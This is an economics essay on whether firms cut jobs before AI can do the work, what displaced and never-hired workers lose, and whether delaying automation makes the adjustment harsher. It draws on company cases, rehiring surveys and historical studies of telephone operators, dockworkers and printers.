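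The estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued, and the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. It also counts jobs, not people out of work. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023, and many people who would otherwise have worked in an office probably have one of those jobs.

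### What it costs to miss the first job

Mass-layoff studies leave out people who were never hired, so the closest evidence on them comes from people who started their careers in a recession, when firms also hired fewer beginners.

In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz followed Canadian men who finished college in good and bad years. Those who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. These graduates started at lower-paying employers and gradually moved to better ones. Graduates with weaker prospects took longer to recover, and some never did.

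If the loss shrinks steadily from 9 percent to nothing over ten years, it adds up to about half a year's pay, compared with the 1.4 years' pay lost by men laid off in good times. If the insurer relies on attrition and the 400 people it would otherwise have hired each lose half a year's pay, they lose about $16 million in total at the median claims wage, compared with $44 million if it dismisses 400 adjusters. Beginners earn less than the median, so their actual loss would be lower.

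This comparison favors attrition, but it may understate the harm attrition does. The 9 percent is an average for everyone who graduated in a bad year, including people who found a good job anyway, so those who missed out probably lost more. Graduates caught up because better employers started hiring again when the recession ended, but an insurer whose software handles the simple claims may never need as many beginners. The people it doesn't hire would then have to build a career elsewhere, without the experience that used to lead to senior jobs.

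### What data would settle the question

To measure the earnings workers lose to AI job cuts, researchers would need to know who lost a job, whether AI was the reason, and what that person earned for years afterward. American records each contain only part of this information. Earnings records don't show why someone left a job. ADP's payroll records show age and occupation but don't identify firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which of the firms use AI. They say the ideal data would cover all employment at frequent intervals and include each worker's age and occupation. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) describes what the government already collects.

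The Dutch records come closer because they link a firm's spending on automation to what happens to each employee. But they leave out occupations and include education for only some workers, so they can't show whether the adjusters or the accountants bore the loss.

To estimate losses among people whom firms never hire, researchers could link school and college records to later earnings. They could then compare young people who left school before local employers began to use AI with those who left after, and do the same in places where employers adopted it later. The results would not be conclusive, because firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

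Researchers can't measure the ten-year losses of people dismissed in 2026 until 2036. But within a year or two, they could use earnings records to check whether displaced office workers lose about 25 percent of their pay in the first year, as men did after mass layoffs in good economic times. They could also see whether people return to work at lower pay, as in the American studies, or at about their old pay, as in the Dutch one.

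## Is AI replacing people before it can do their work?

A claims adjuster who loses her job to software can lose a lot of money over the following years, however well the software works. But if it works badly, or only slightly better than she did, hardly anyone benefits from the change.

### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that is good enough to replace people but not much more productive than they were. Self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus are typical examples.

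In their account, automation affects the demand for workers in two ways. It takes tasks away from people, which lowers demand. It also makes things cheaper, so customers buy more of them or spend the savings on something else, which creates work for the people who supply it. So-so technology takes away as many tasks as excellent technology does, but it saves so little money that it creates hardly any new work.

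Suppose the insurer replaces 400 adjusters, who cost $31.2 million a year, with software that costs $28 million, saving $3.2 million. If the adjusters all find jobs that pay $10,000 less, they lose $4 million, so society is $800,000 a year worse off. The insurer buys the software anyway. If the software cost $10 million, the same dismissals would leave society $17.2 million a year better off.

So-so automation is easy to confuse with software that fails, but a firm usually notices when its software fails and may rehire people. The insurer that saves $3.2 million has no reason to rehire anyone, so counting rehired workers won't measure the harm from so-so automation.

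### Klarna, Ford, Syndio and Block

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, introduced a customer service chatbot in early 2024 and said it did the work of 700 agents. In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too much on automation, as Hong (2026) recounts in *‘AI rebounding’*. Klarna said it needed people for "complex, sensitive cases" and was hiring only a "small number."

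Klarna kept the chatbot, and by November 2025 it said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna also reports that its headcount fell 49 percent in the three years to the end of 2025, while revenue rose 104 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects to go from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20 percent leave each year. At that rate Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it replaced nobody, so the plan leaves room for a good deal of hiring.

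Accounts differ on whom Klarna's mistake harmed. According to CX Foundation (2026), Siemiatkowski says that no Klarna employee lost a job, because the company used fewer outside contractors and left vacancies unfilled. GPA, however, reports layoffs. If Siemiatkowski is right, the mistake mainly harmed the contractors' agents, who weren't in Klarna's headcount, and customers whose problems the chatbot couldn't solve.

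Ford's mistake was much more expensive. It installed more than 900 AI cameras to find defects and used automated tools to design vehicles, but its most experienced engineers left before it had recorded what they knew (Sellers, 2026, *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces*). Over three years Ford brought in 350 veterans to train younger staff and reprogram the tools. Some had worked for Ford before and others came from its suppliers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). They now run compulsory weekly reviews of new designs.

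In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, and its chief executive credits the whole effort with saving hundreds of millions of dollars. Even at $300,000 each, the 350 engineers would cost only $105 million a year. By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford, and therefore its shareholders, $4.8 billion a year, though AI accounts for at most part of that. Drivers also had to take their cars in for repairs.

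The evidence doesn't fully support the common description of Ford as a company that fired people for AI and then took them back. The 350 engineers it reportedly rehired include people it promoted or hired for the first time, and a Ford vice president was vague about why the earlier engineers had left, as Stan (2026) notes in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*. Some of those who left may have retired.

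Syndio, which sells software for analyzing pay, cut a number of jobs in May 2026 as it reorganized around AI. It also gave some of the remaining staff more responsibility and a quota, and several of them resigned. In August it rehired Jonathan Vidales, a labor economist it had dismissed after five years, when he applied for a new opening. Syndio's chief executive, Colacurcio (2026), describes these events in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back*. The company planned badly, misjudging which employees it needed and which would stay. As a result, Vidales was out of the job for about three months.

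Block, a payments company, made the largest of these cuts relative to its size. In February 2026 it announced that it would lay off about 4,000 people, nearly half its workforce, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited what AI could do, according to CareerMetrics' *AI Layoffs Are Backfiring*. His statement is weak evidence that AI can do their work. It would be stronger evidence if Block kept its products running and improving for a couple of years without refilling the posts.

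### What surveys of regret and rehiring measure

Several companies, all of which sell to employers, have tried to measure how often employers reverse AI layoffs. The SHL figures below come from SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), the Careerminds figures from People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire as 33% of companies lose critical skills and expertise*, and the Gartner figures and Robert Half's sample from TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026).

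| Company | What it sells | Whom it asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHL | Tests of employees' abilities | 1,029 American and 1,007 British workers, June and July 2026 | 19 percent of the Americans and 13 percent of the British said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |
| Robert Half | Recruitment | 2,000 hiring managers, spring 2026 | About 3 in 10 had restored posts they cut because of AI |
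| Careerminds | Help for laid-off workers | 600 HR professionals who had carried out layoffs, February 2026 | Two in three employers that cut jobs because of AI were rehiring |
| Gartner | Research and advice | 321 customer service leaders, October 2025 | 20 percent had cut staff as they adopted AI |

A recruitment agency benefits when employers believe they still need people, and SHL benefits when employers believe they should test staff before dismissing them. These interests probably influence which numbers the companies publicize, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

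Reports of the Robert Half result also differ. TechSpot gives 29 percent as a share of all the companies surveyed. Hong reports 32 percent from a later round, in July, as a share of managers whose organizations had cut posts because of AI. Hong's version is more believable, since TechSpot's would mean that at least 29 percent of all companies had already cut posts because of AI. Only 20 percent of Gartner's service leaders had cut staff at all. If a third of those reversed some of their cuts, about one service department in 15 has cut too far and then partly reversed the cuts.

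Employers sometimes restore jobs for reasons other than the software failing. In the July survey, where managers could give several reasons, 39 percent of those who had restored jobs said that business had grown, and 40 percent said the work needed institutional knowledge that AI lacked. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* gives another version of the results, in which 37 percent blamed staff who had not fully adopted the tools.

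News reports often mix survey results with forecasts from Gartner and the research firm Forrester. Gartner expects that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30 percent of the people they laid off because of AI, often at a much higher cost, according to Tilo (2026) in *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*. Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of such layoffs, but to move the jobs offshore or refill them at significantly lower pay. It also found that 55 percent of employers regret laying people off for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. An employer can regret a layoff because morale collapsed, even if the software works.

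If Gartner's forecast is right, owners bear the cost of their own mistake. If Forrester's is right, workers lose out a second time, and some of the returning jobs go to people in other countries. Both could happen, because a firm has less room to bargain when it needs a specialist's lost knowledge back than when it needs more people to answer phones.

In SHL's survey, 51 percent of workers who said their employer had asked them back wanted a substantial raise, 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security and 40 percent wanted to know how AI would affect the job. The survey doesn't show how many employers agreed to these demands. Only 8 percent of the workers AI had replaced would refuse to return whatever the terms, so many might come back for less than they asked.

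Employers who change their minds about cutting jobs tend to do so soon. In a survey of HR staff described by The HR Digest, about half had begun rehiring within six months, and nearly a third said that restoring the jobs cost more than cutting them had saved. An adjuster earning $78,020 a year who is out of work for six months and returns at her old pay loses about $39,000 before benefits, roughly a third of what men laid off in good economic times lose on average over 20 years. Workers who aren't rehired bear the larger, lasting losses.

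### Did AI replace a fifth of American workers?

The SHL figure can't be right for the country as a whole. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19.1 percent would be about 31 million people. That is almost as many as all the white-collar jobs in the United States, which the Burning Glass Institute puts at 31.9 million.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, found that employers cited AI in 54,836 planned job cuts in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, Hong reports. SHL's figure is about 175 times the combined total of about 176,000. Challenger counts only the cuts that employers announce and openly attribute to AI, but it seems very unlikely that its count misses more than 99 percent of all job cuts due to AI.

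Official layoff data are also hard to reconcile with SHL's survey. In 2011, a poor year for jobs, American employers laid off or dismissed about 1.7 million people a month for all reasons, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that pace, they would have made about 75 million layoffs and dismissals between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the survey. For the survey's result to hold, about four in ten of those would have to be cases in which AI replaced someone and the employer then wanted the person back. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed, people in the occupations most exposed to AI didn't become more likely than others to leave their jobs.

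Several things could have inflated the answers. As SmarterArticles words it, the question covers people who had been "laid off or replaced by AI," so a factory worker laid off for a month and then called back might have said yes. Respondents also had to guess why they lost their jobs. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 24 percent reported losing a job this way and being asked back, although they have had the least time for that to happen.

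SHL's 19 percent is a share of everyone who answered, including people who never lost a job, so it doesn't show what share of displaced workers get their jobs back. Hong's headline misreports it as employers asking back nearly 20 percent of the workers AI replaced.

### Cuts that firms blame on AI

Some layoffs that firms attribute to AI have little connection to what the software can do. Colacurcio borrows two terms for this from Julie Averill, a former Lululemon executive. "AI wishing" means believing that AI will solve a problem, and "AI washing" means crediting AI with job cuts when the efficiency doesn't exist yet. A firm that hired too many people during the pandemic, or is losing customers, may prefer to tell investors that it has become more efficient.

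Other firms cut jobs to pay for AI. Bussewitz (2026), writing for the Associated Press, counts these cuts among the AI-related layoffs that companies have announced this year. Amazon has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025 while planning to spend $200 billion on AI infrastructure, according to CareerMetrics. If some of those cuts freed up money for data centers, those workers lost their jobs because of AI, but software may not have taken over their work.

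Job cuts wrongly blamed on AI distort estimates of premature automation in both directions. When a firm blames AI for cuts it made because sales were weak, the case looks like a failure of AI if the firm rehires when sales recover, and like a success if it never rehires. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about reversals, because investors may have welcomed the original cut, as Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz.

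Employers may now gain by citing AI as the reason for a layoff. A tax on jobs that AI replaces would probably change the reasons they give, because they would then gain by citing something else.

### Too early in 2025, on time in 2027

AI tools improve quickly, which can turn a bad decision into a good one within two years. By Klarna's count, its chatbot took on the work of about 150 more agents between the start of 2025 and November, though growth in the number of customers may explain part of that. Suppose the insurer's software costs $10 million a year and takes over 400,000 claims from the 400 adjusters. Each claim that it mishandles and an adjuster would have handled correctly costs $600 to put right. If the share of such mistakes halves every year, the sums look like this:

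| Year | Claims mishandled | Cost of the mistakes | Insurer's yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | $28.8 million | −$7.6 million |
| 2026 | 6% | $14.4 million | $6.8 million |
| 2027 | 3% | $7.2 million | $14.0 million |

In 2025 the insurer would lose money by cutting the posts. In 2026 it would save money, but the adjusters would lose $4 million, so society would gain only $2.8 million, which is close to so-so automation. By 2027 the gain would be substantial. Waiting until then costs the insurer only one year's modest saving and gives it time to test the software.

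An insurer that cuts staff in 2025, rehires them in 2026 and cuts them again in 2027 lays off the same people twice. A returning worker should therefore care as much about the length of the contract as about the pay. Bussewitz reports that Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, advises asking for a renewable one-year contract with a payment if the employer ends it early.

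Better models don't fix every kind of mistake. Ford's tools lacked knowledge that the company had never written down, and a more capable model can't learn it from engineers who have left. An insurer that replaces adjusters who know which local repair shops pad their bills could lose the same kind of knowledge and have to relearn it at its own expense.

### How common premature cuts are

Somewhere between a fifth and two-thirds of the firms that cut jobs because of AI appear to have cut too far. The most usable starting point is 32 percent of managers whose organizations had cut posts because of AI, from Robert Half's July survey. Leaving out everyone who mentioned growing business reduces this to about 20 percent, but that is too strict because some of those managers also found that the AI fell short. Careerminds' figure is two in three. The lower half of the range seems more likely, given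 who paid for the surveys.

The share of job cuts that came too early is probably smaller than the share of firms that made some cuts too early. Klarna hired back a small number of agents while its workforce kept shrinking, and Ford still has over 5,000 fewer workers than in 2020. Firms seem to misjudge part of a cut more often than all of it.

Across the economy, employers have not cut more jobs than the technology could replace. SHRM (2026), an association of HR professionals, estimates that 5.1 percent of American jobs are already at least half automated and face no other barrier to replacement, such as customers who insist on dealing with a person. That is about 8 million jobs, far more than the 176,000 cuts that employers have blamed on AI since the start of 2025. Many of those cuts could still be premature if firms eliminated jobs that the technology can't yet do.

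Payroll records could replace most of the guesswork about whether companies are cutting jobs before AI can do the work. American states collect each worker's earnings from each employer every quarter, so researchers could count how many laid-off people return to the same firm within two years, and at what pay. The analytics company Visier has found a rise in such rehiring among 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, but its data don't show why it happened, as Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) points out. Researchers would also need employers to state their reason when they announce a layoff, before they know how it turns out. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026) classifies Ford's case as an AI incident, but news reports are a poor substitute for these records because they only include companies whose mistakes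 become public.

So-so automation would still not show up in these records, because the firm never rehires. To find it, researchers would need to compare the full cost of handling a claim before and after the software arrived, including the hours the remaining adjusters spend correcting the software's mistakes.

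## Does waiting make the adjustment harsher?

An insurer that waits until the software works avoids paying for the software's mistakes. People who want to automate sooner object that waiting hurts workers later, when a rival or a recession forces the insurer to cut 400 jobs at once instead of a few dozen a year. This objection holds only if sudden cuts hurt workers more than gradual ones and firms that delay automation make sudden cuts more often than firms that start early. The evidence for the second condition is thinner.

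### Slow decline in Sweden

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed about 877,000 Swedes aged 25 to 36 in 1985. They used American government handbooks to find occupations, such as typing, where employment later fell by at least a quarter. They then compared people who started in those occupations with people of the same age, sex, education, income and region who started in others.

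Over the next 28 years, the people in declining occupations earned 2 to 5 percent less in total and were employed for two to six fewer months. Those losses are small given that the occupations ended up with roughly 18 to 33 percent fewer jobs than if they had grown like the others. By comparison, Swedes who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning 11 percent less after five years.

The two figures measure different things, because the 2 to 5 percent is an average that includes typists who never lost a job. It suggests that fewer people are laid off when an occupation shrinks slowly, but it doesn't show that each layoff hurts less. By 2013, a little over 70 percent of the workers in the study had left their 1985 occupation or stopped working, so employers could shrink an occupation a good deal just by hiring fewer people.

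People who had been in the bottom third of their occupation by pay did worse than average, losing 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of employment. Edin and colleagues think that the best-paid typists left early by choice, while the worst-paid left when they lost their jobs and then struggled to find others. The worst-paid workers had these losses even though the change took place over 28 years in a country that spends heavily on retraining.

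The study comes closest to testing pace when it compares occupations that shrank by different amounts over the same 28 years, so the ones that shrank most also shrank fastest. Workers lost almost nothing in occupations that shrank a little, and the losses were concentrated in those that shrank a lot. This fits the idea that harm rises more than proportionally with speed, as it does when displaced workers compete for the same retraining places, but the study can't separate the speed of a decline from its size.

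### Telephone operators, one city at a time

The change was much more sudden for American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Then AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began to install dial telephones and mechanical switches. Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years, but the changeover took a few minutes.

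Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had replaced their switchboards by 1940. In those cities, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to trace about 27,500 operators from one census to the next, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighborhoods and with operators in cities that still had switchboards.

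Ten years later, operators who were over 25 at the time of the change were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working because of it. The effect on younger operators' chances of working was smaller and less certain. Operators of all ages who still had jobs were typically in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those they would otherwise have had. A 1933 government report covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, many of them after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

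The next generation did much better. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have jobs as those before it, because they became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had fallen much, though wage records from the period are poor. New jobs replaced the lost ones less fully in manufacturing towns and in places where the Depression had left few vacancies.

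These young women would have lost the chance to become operators even under attrition. The sudden change also harmed women who already had the job and had planned to stay in it. Attrition would have spared them, and in these cities it would probably have done the young women little harm, because other employers wanted to hire them.

AT&T also had unusually high turnover, up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, 64 percent of the operators in an exchange would leave within two years and 78 percent within three, about as many as the company needed to lose. A company with two or three years' notice could therefore have avoided most dismissals by filling vacancies with temporary staff. But the high average rate did not apply to career operators, who were not planning to leave and who suffered most.

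AT&T was also slow to automate. Inventors had built mechanical switches in the 1880s, but the company did not begin to adopt them until the late 1910s and finished only in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2023), Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay partly to how closely call switching was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Early switches were also no better than operators on cost or performance, so part of the wait was sensible. Meanwhile, the number of operators whose jobs the switches would eventually replace grew with the network. By the early 1920s, operators made up about half of AT&T's workforce.

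AT&T's switch to dial telephones did not end in a nationwide wave of dismissals. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of the company's network in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. AT&T could spread the change over decades because it had few competitors and most of its customers, unlike an insurer's, could not switch to a rival with newer equipment.

### Dockworkers and printers

Unions sometimes choose between negotiating terms for new machinery and holding it off for as long as they can. Dockworkers on the American West Coast negotiated terms in 1960, while newspaper printers in London held out until 1986.

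Before 1960, work rules on the West Coast docks limited the weight of each load, set the size of work gangs and sometimes required workers to handle the same cargo twice. The dockworkers' union, the ILWU, saw trucks and railroads taking coastal cargo and feared that the government would step in. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) reports that the union decided informally in 1957 to let employers buy out the rules.

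The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labor-saving machinery, change working methods and stop hiring men they did not need, as long as they did not make each man work faster. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund, on top of $1.5 million already set aside. The fund paid for early retirement and other benefits, and guaranteed every fully registered dockworker a minimum number of paid hours.

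The guarantee covered hours lost to new methods but not hours lost to a slump in trade. If the fund ran short, payments shrank in proportion, so workers rather than employers would bear the cost if mechanization went faster than expected. The agreement covered only men who were already fully registered, which left out anyone who might join later.

Figures that Keesling took from the employers' association show what followed:

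| Year | Hours worked | Tons handled per hour | Guarantee of paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 million | 0.84 | Agreed in October |
| 1966 | 26.7 million | 1.17 | Dropped in the new contract |
| 1970 | 19.7 million | 2.01 | None |
| 1972 | 15.8 million | 2.58 | Restored |
| 1977 | 12.0 million | 4.70 | In force |

For the first six years the dockworkers needed little protection, because trade grew faster than productivity and work increased. In 1966 the union gave up the guarantee in a contract that raised wages and paid older men $13,000 to retire. Containers then spread, and the work began to disappear. In 1971 the dockworkers went on strike for 134 days, partly over a new guarantee, and won one of 36 hours a week. Employers funded it partly with a charge of a dollar a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked near the ports.

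The agreement did not guarantee a smooth transition, because the protection lapsed just before the dockworkers needed it and they had to strike to get it back. But most of the cut in hours happened without the mass dismissal that people who want to automate sooner warn of, and those who kept their jobs have done very well. The employers' *Contract Highlights* puts the average pay of full-time registered workers at $243,000 in 2024. Employers have a reason to publicize high pay, and the figure leaves out people who could no longer get work on the docks.

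In London, print unions resisted computer typesetting, which let journalists type in their own articles and made the printers who retyped them unnecessary. *The Times* stopped publishing for almost a year, from the end of 1978, in a dispute over the technology. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, moved its four national newspapers to a new plant in Wapping, in east London. About 5,500 workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them and kept printing. The strikers gave up after about a year. Unemployment in Britain was about 11 percent at the time.

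Resistance won the printers years of good pay, even though they look like a clear example of waiting too long. A printer who retired in 1984 probably did better than he would have under an early deal, while younger printers lost their jobs overnight in a bad labor market. The delay shifted the loss from older printers to younger ones, and the same could happen in any office where senior staff have the most say over whether to accept new software.

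The outcomes also differ for reasons largely unrelated to when automation started. Air Freight News (2023) attributes the growth of West Coast ports to early mechanization, in contrast to union resistance on the East and Gulf coasts, but it also mentions the surge in trade with Asia. That trade made the dockworkers' adjustment much easier. If the ports had handled only as much cargo in 1977 as in 1960, they would have needed about 4.2 million hours of work instead of 12 million, a fall of 82 percent from 1960 instead of 49 percent. Even an early agreement could not have achieved a cut of that size through retirement alone.

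### Firms that wait while their rivals automate

The printers' employer forced the change, but supporters of early automation more often expect competitors to force it, and studies of industrial robots give them some support. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examines 55,390 French manufacturing firms, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters produced more and employed more people, but their competitors shrank and employment across the industry fell.

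*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found a similar pattern in Spain between 1990 and 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employed about 10 percent more people, while firms without robots lost a substantial number of jobs.

A worker would clearly rather be at a firm that adopts than at its rival, but workers wouldn't necessarily be better off if every firm adopted early. The French adopters grew by taking business from competitors, which not every firm can do at once. Settling claims more cheaply doesn't cause more car accidents, so an insurer that automates early can add adjusters' jobs mainly by taking policyholders from other insurers. If all insurers start automating in 2027, none gets ahead and the industry still loses the same jobs.

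In Spain, better-run firms were more likely to adopt robots, so some of the firms that didn't might have shrunk anyway. A firm that loses customers over several years can often shrink through attrition. The studies show that firms that wait lose jobs, but not that they lose them in one sudden cut.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, describe how this could happen suddenly even if AI improves steadily. In their model, firms can employ people, rent copies of an AI system, or combine the two. The outcome depends on whether mixed teams do better than teams of only people or only AI.

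If people and AI complement each other, firms use both and employ slightly fewer people each time the AI improves. In one example, a firm's number of human specialists falls smoothly from 4.6 to zero. If mixed teams do worse than separate ones, some firms employ only people, others use only AI, and the two kinds compete on cost. In a second example, all twelve specialists in the economy have jobs until the AI becomes slightly better at coordinating with copies of itself, which makes the AI-only firms cheaper. Every firm that employs only people then closes, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

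The formula for pay in the second case shows why nothing seems to happen for so long:

w = r × a(human) / a(AI)

Here a(human) is the output per person in the best firm that employs only people, a(AI) is the output per copy in the best firm that uses only AI, and r is what a copy costs. The formula holds as long as the wage w stays above the lowest pay people will accept.

Suppose an adjuster settles 1,000 claims a year and a copy of the software costs $10,000. When the copy settles 125 claims, each claim costs $80, so an insurer that employs only people can pay each adjuster up to $80,000 and still match that cost. When the copy settles 160 claims, the insurer can pay only $62,500. If adjusters won't work for less than $60,000, they all keep their jobs until the copy settles about 167 claims, and then they all lose them.

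In this model, pay falls by a quarter before anyone is out of work, which gives an early warning. Real employers seldom cut pay, so the warning might instead be shrinking profits at firms that use little AI. A government that tracked only the number of jobs would miss either sign until it was too late.

The model supports an early start less than it seems to. Every firm in it adopts AI as soon as doing so is profitable, so none delays. Whether the change is gradual or sudden depends on whether people and AI work well together, which is a feature of the technology and not of when a firm starts. Imas and colleagues also show that improving AI can turn a gradual path into a sudden one. An insurer could start with mixed teams in 2027, cut staff gradually for years, and then find that software alone does the work more cheaply than any team that includes people. Imas and colleagues present these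 outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts, and their model leaves out rules and long contracts, which would slow the change.

### Cuts that wait for a recession

Even if rivals don't force a firm to cut jobs, a fall in sales may. Jaimovich and Siu (2020) found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that nearly all of the decline in routine jobs in the United States since the mid-1980s happened in recessions. Employment in these jobs did not recover afterward.

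Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared employers' requirements in online job advertisements before and after the 2007–2009 recession. Employers in the cities hit hardest raised their requirements for education and computer skills the most, and kept them high after the local economy had recovered. Firms there also invested more in new equipment. This suggests that employers used the recession to reorganize work in ways that technology had already made possible.

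Even slow declines can therefore happen in bursts. In Sweden, people in shrinking occupations lost the most income during the recessions of the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Goldman's economists likewise found that losing a job in a shrinking occupation does more harm in a recession.

A worker earning $60,000 a year loses about $168,000 over 20 years if laid off in a deep slump, compared with $84,000 in good times. These figures use a 5 percent discount rate. If the employer delays the layoff by six years, the loss in today's money falls to about $125,000 in a slump and $63,000 in good times. Waiting therefore leaves the worker better off than being laid off now in good times, unless the chance that the later layoff falls in a slump is more than about one in three.

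The calculation leaves out that the worker will be six years older, and older people are more likely to give up work after losing a job. The one-in-three threshold therefore makes waiting look too favorable for people in their fifties. But the calculation does show that delay itself does not hurt workers, who lose from it when it makes them more likely to lose their jobs at a bad time.

A firm that automates only when something forces it to is quite likely to do so at a bad time, since falling sales are one of the main things that force firms to cut costs. A firm that sets its own date can avoid automating in a slump, or at least postpone the job cuts if one arrives. However, the evidence on recessions doesn't show that the firms that cut routine jobs had put off automation. Some may have been weak firms that the downturn would have closed anyway.

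Recessions can also slow automation. AT&T's investment in mechanical switches fell during the Depression, and the spread of dial telephones slowed in the late 1930s. But telephone exchanges were expensive to build, while an insurer can subscribe to AI software with little money up front, so I expect the next recession to speed up the use of AI more than it slows it.

### Which kind of delay does harm

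Comparisons of slow and fast transitions tend to overstate the benefit of going slowly. The Swedish occupations may have shrunk slowly because machines could take over only a little of the work at a time, which would also have made it easier for people to move to other work. Growing trade softened the change on the docks, and high turnover softened the sudden change for telephone operators. A sudden change could do much more harm to a workforce with lower turnover.

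None of these cases shows what would have happened to the same workers if their employers had started earlier. Lehr and Restrepo have to use a model to answer that question for Colombia's tariffs, and they find that the best reform would have started immediately but moved more slowly. That supports starting early only if the change is gradual, because dismissing 400 adjusters at once is as sudden in 2027 as in 2033.

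How people use the time a delay gives them matters more. The West Coast union used three years to negotiate, and employers spent the following years paying older men to leave. The London printers had about a decade but no agreement on what would happen to them when the machines came. AT&T gave its exchanges two or three years to prepare, but preparing the equipment did not find new work for the women who had made careers as operators, and they were still badly hurt.

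An insurer could decide in 2027 to wait until 2033 to buy the software, and use the time to prepare. About 330 of its permanent adjusters would leave by then at the usual rate, and it could fill every vacancy in claims with someone on a contract ending in 2033. It would then need to dismiss about 70 people instead of 400, and could postpone those dismissals if 2033 turned out to be a bad year. The temporary staff would also lose their jobs, but they would have known the date from the start.

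An insurer that makes no decision in 2027, keeps hiring permanent adjusters, and acts only when its sales fall would dismiss all 400 at a particularly bad time. The evidence counts against that kind of delay, but gives little reason to fear one that has a date, a hiring plan and money set aside for those who will lose their jobs.

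## What owners, customers, taxpayers and towns pay

An insurer can reduce what its adjusters lose by setting a date for its job cuts and putting money aside. Its owners and policyholders, taxpayers, and the towns around its offices also share the costs and gains.

### Owners

If investors expect a company to profit from replacing staff with AI, its share price should rise when it announces the cuts. The insurer that saves $21.2 million a year gains about $277 million in present value over 20 years, at a discount rate of 5 percent. If its shares were worth $10 billion in total, their price should rise by nearly 3 percent.

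Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, analyzed hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), he writes that share prices on average hardly moved when companies announced AI layoffs. Block's shares jumped, but shares fell or barely changed after more than half of the announcements.

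Other findings look worse for owners. Goldman Sachs analysts found that when companies explained recent layoffs with harmless-sounding reasons such as automation, their shares fell an average of 2 percent (Clifford, 2025, *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*). The Financial Times found that shares of companies that cited AI did almost 10 percent worse than the Nasdaq index over the next 30 trading days (Сизов, 2026, *Monday.com і ще 20 ІТ компаній*).

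CNBC counted 23 large companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By May 15, 2026, 13 were trading an average of about 25 percent below their price on the day of the announcement, according to briefs.co's *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). That average leaves out the other ten. If their shares had risen by 25 percent, the average loss across all 23 would have been only about 3 percent.

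Over a longer period, more unrelated news affects the share price. Salesforce shares fell more than 10 percent in one week in November 2026, when a report of new layoffs coincided with a cyberattack (Silverman, *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*). Ma's result is probably the most reliable of the four, because it measures the reaction to the announcement itself and covers many companies.

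Goldman's analysts think investors don't believe the companies. Companies that announced layoffs had faster growth in debt and interest costs than similar companies, and slower profit growth, so they may have cut jobs because they were short of money. If so, the falling share price reflects trouble that began before the layoffs. A share price that hardly moves could also mean that investors had expected the cuts, or that they expect competitors to make the same savings and force selling prices down.

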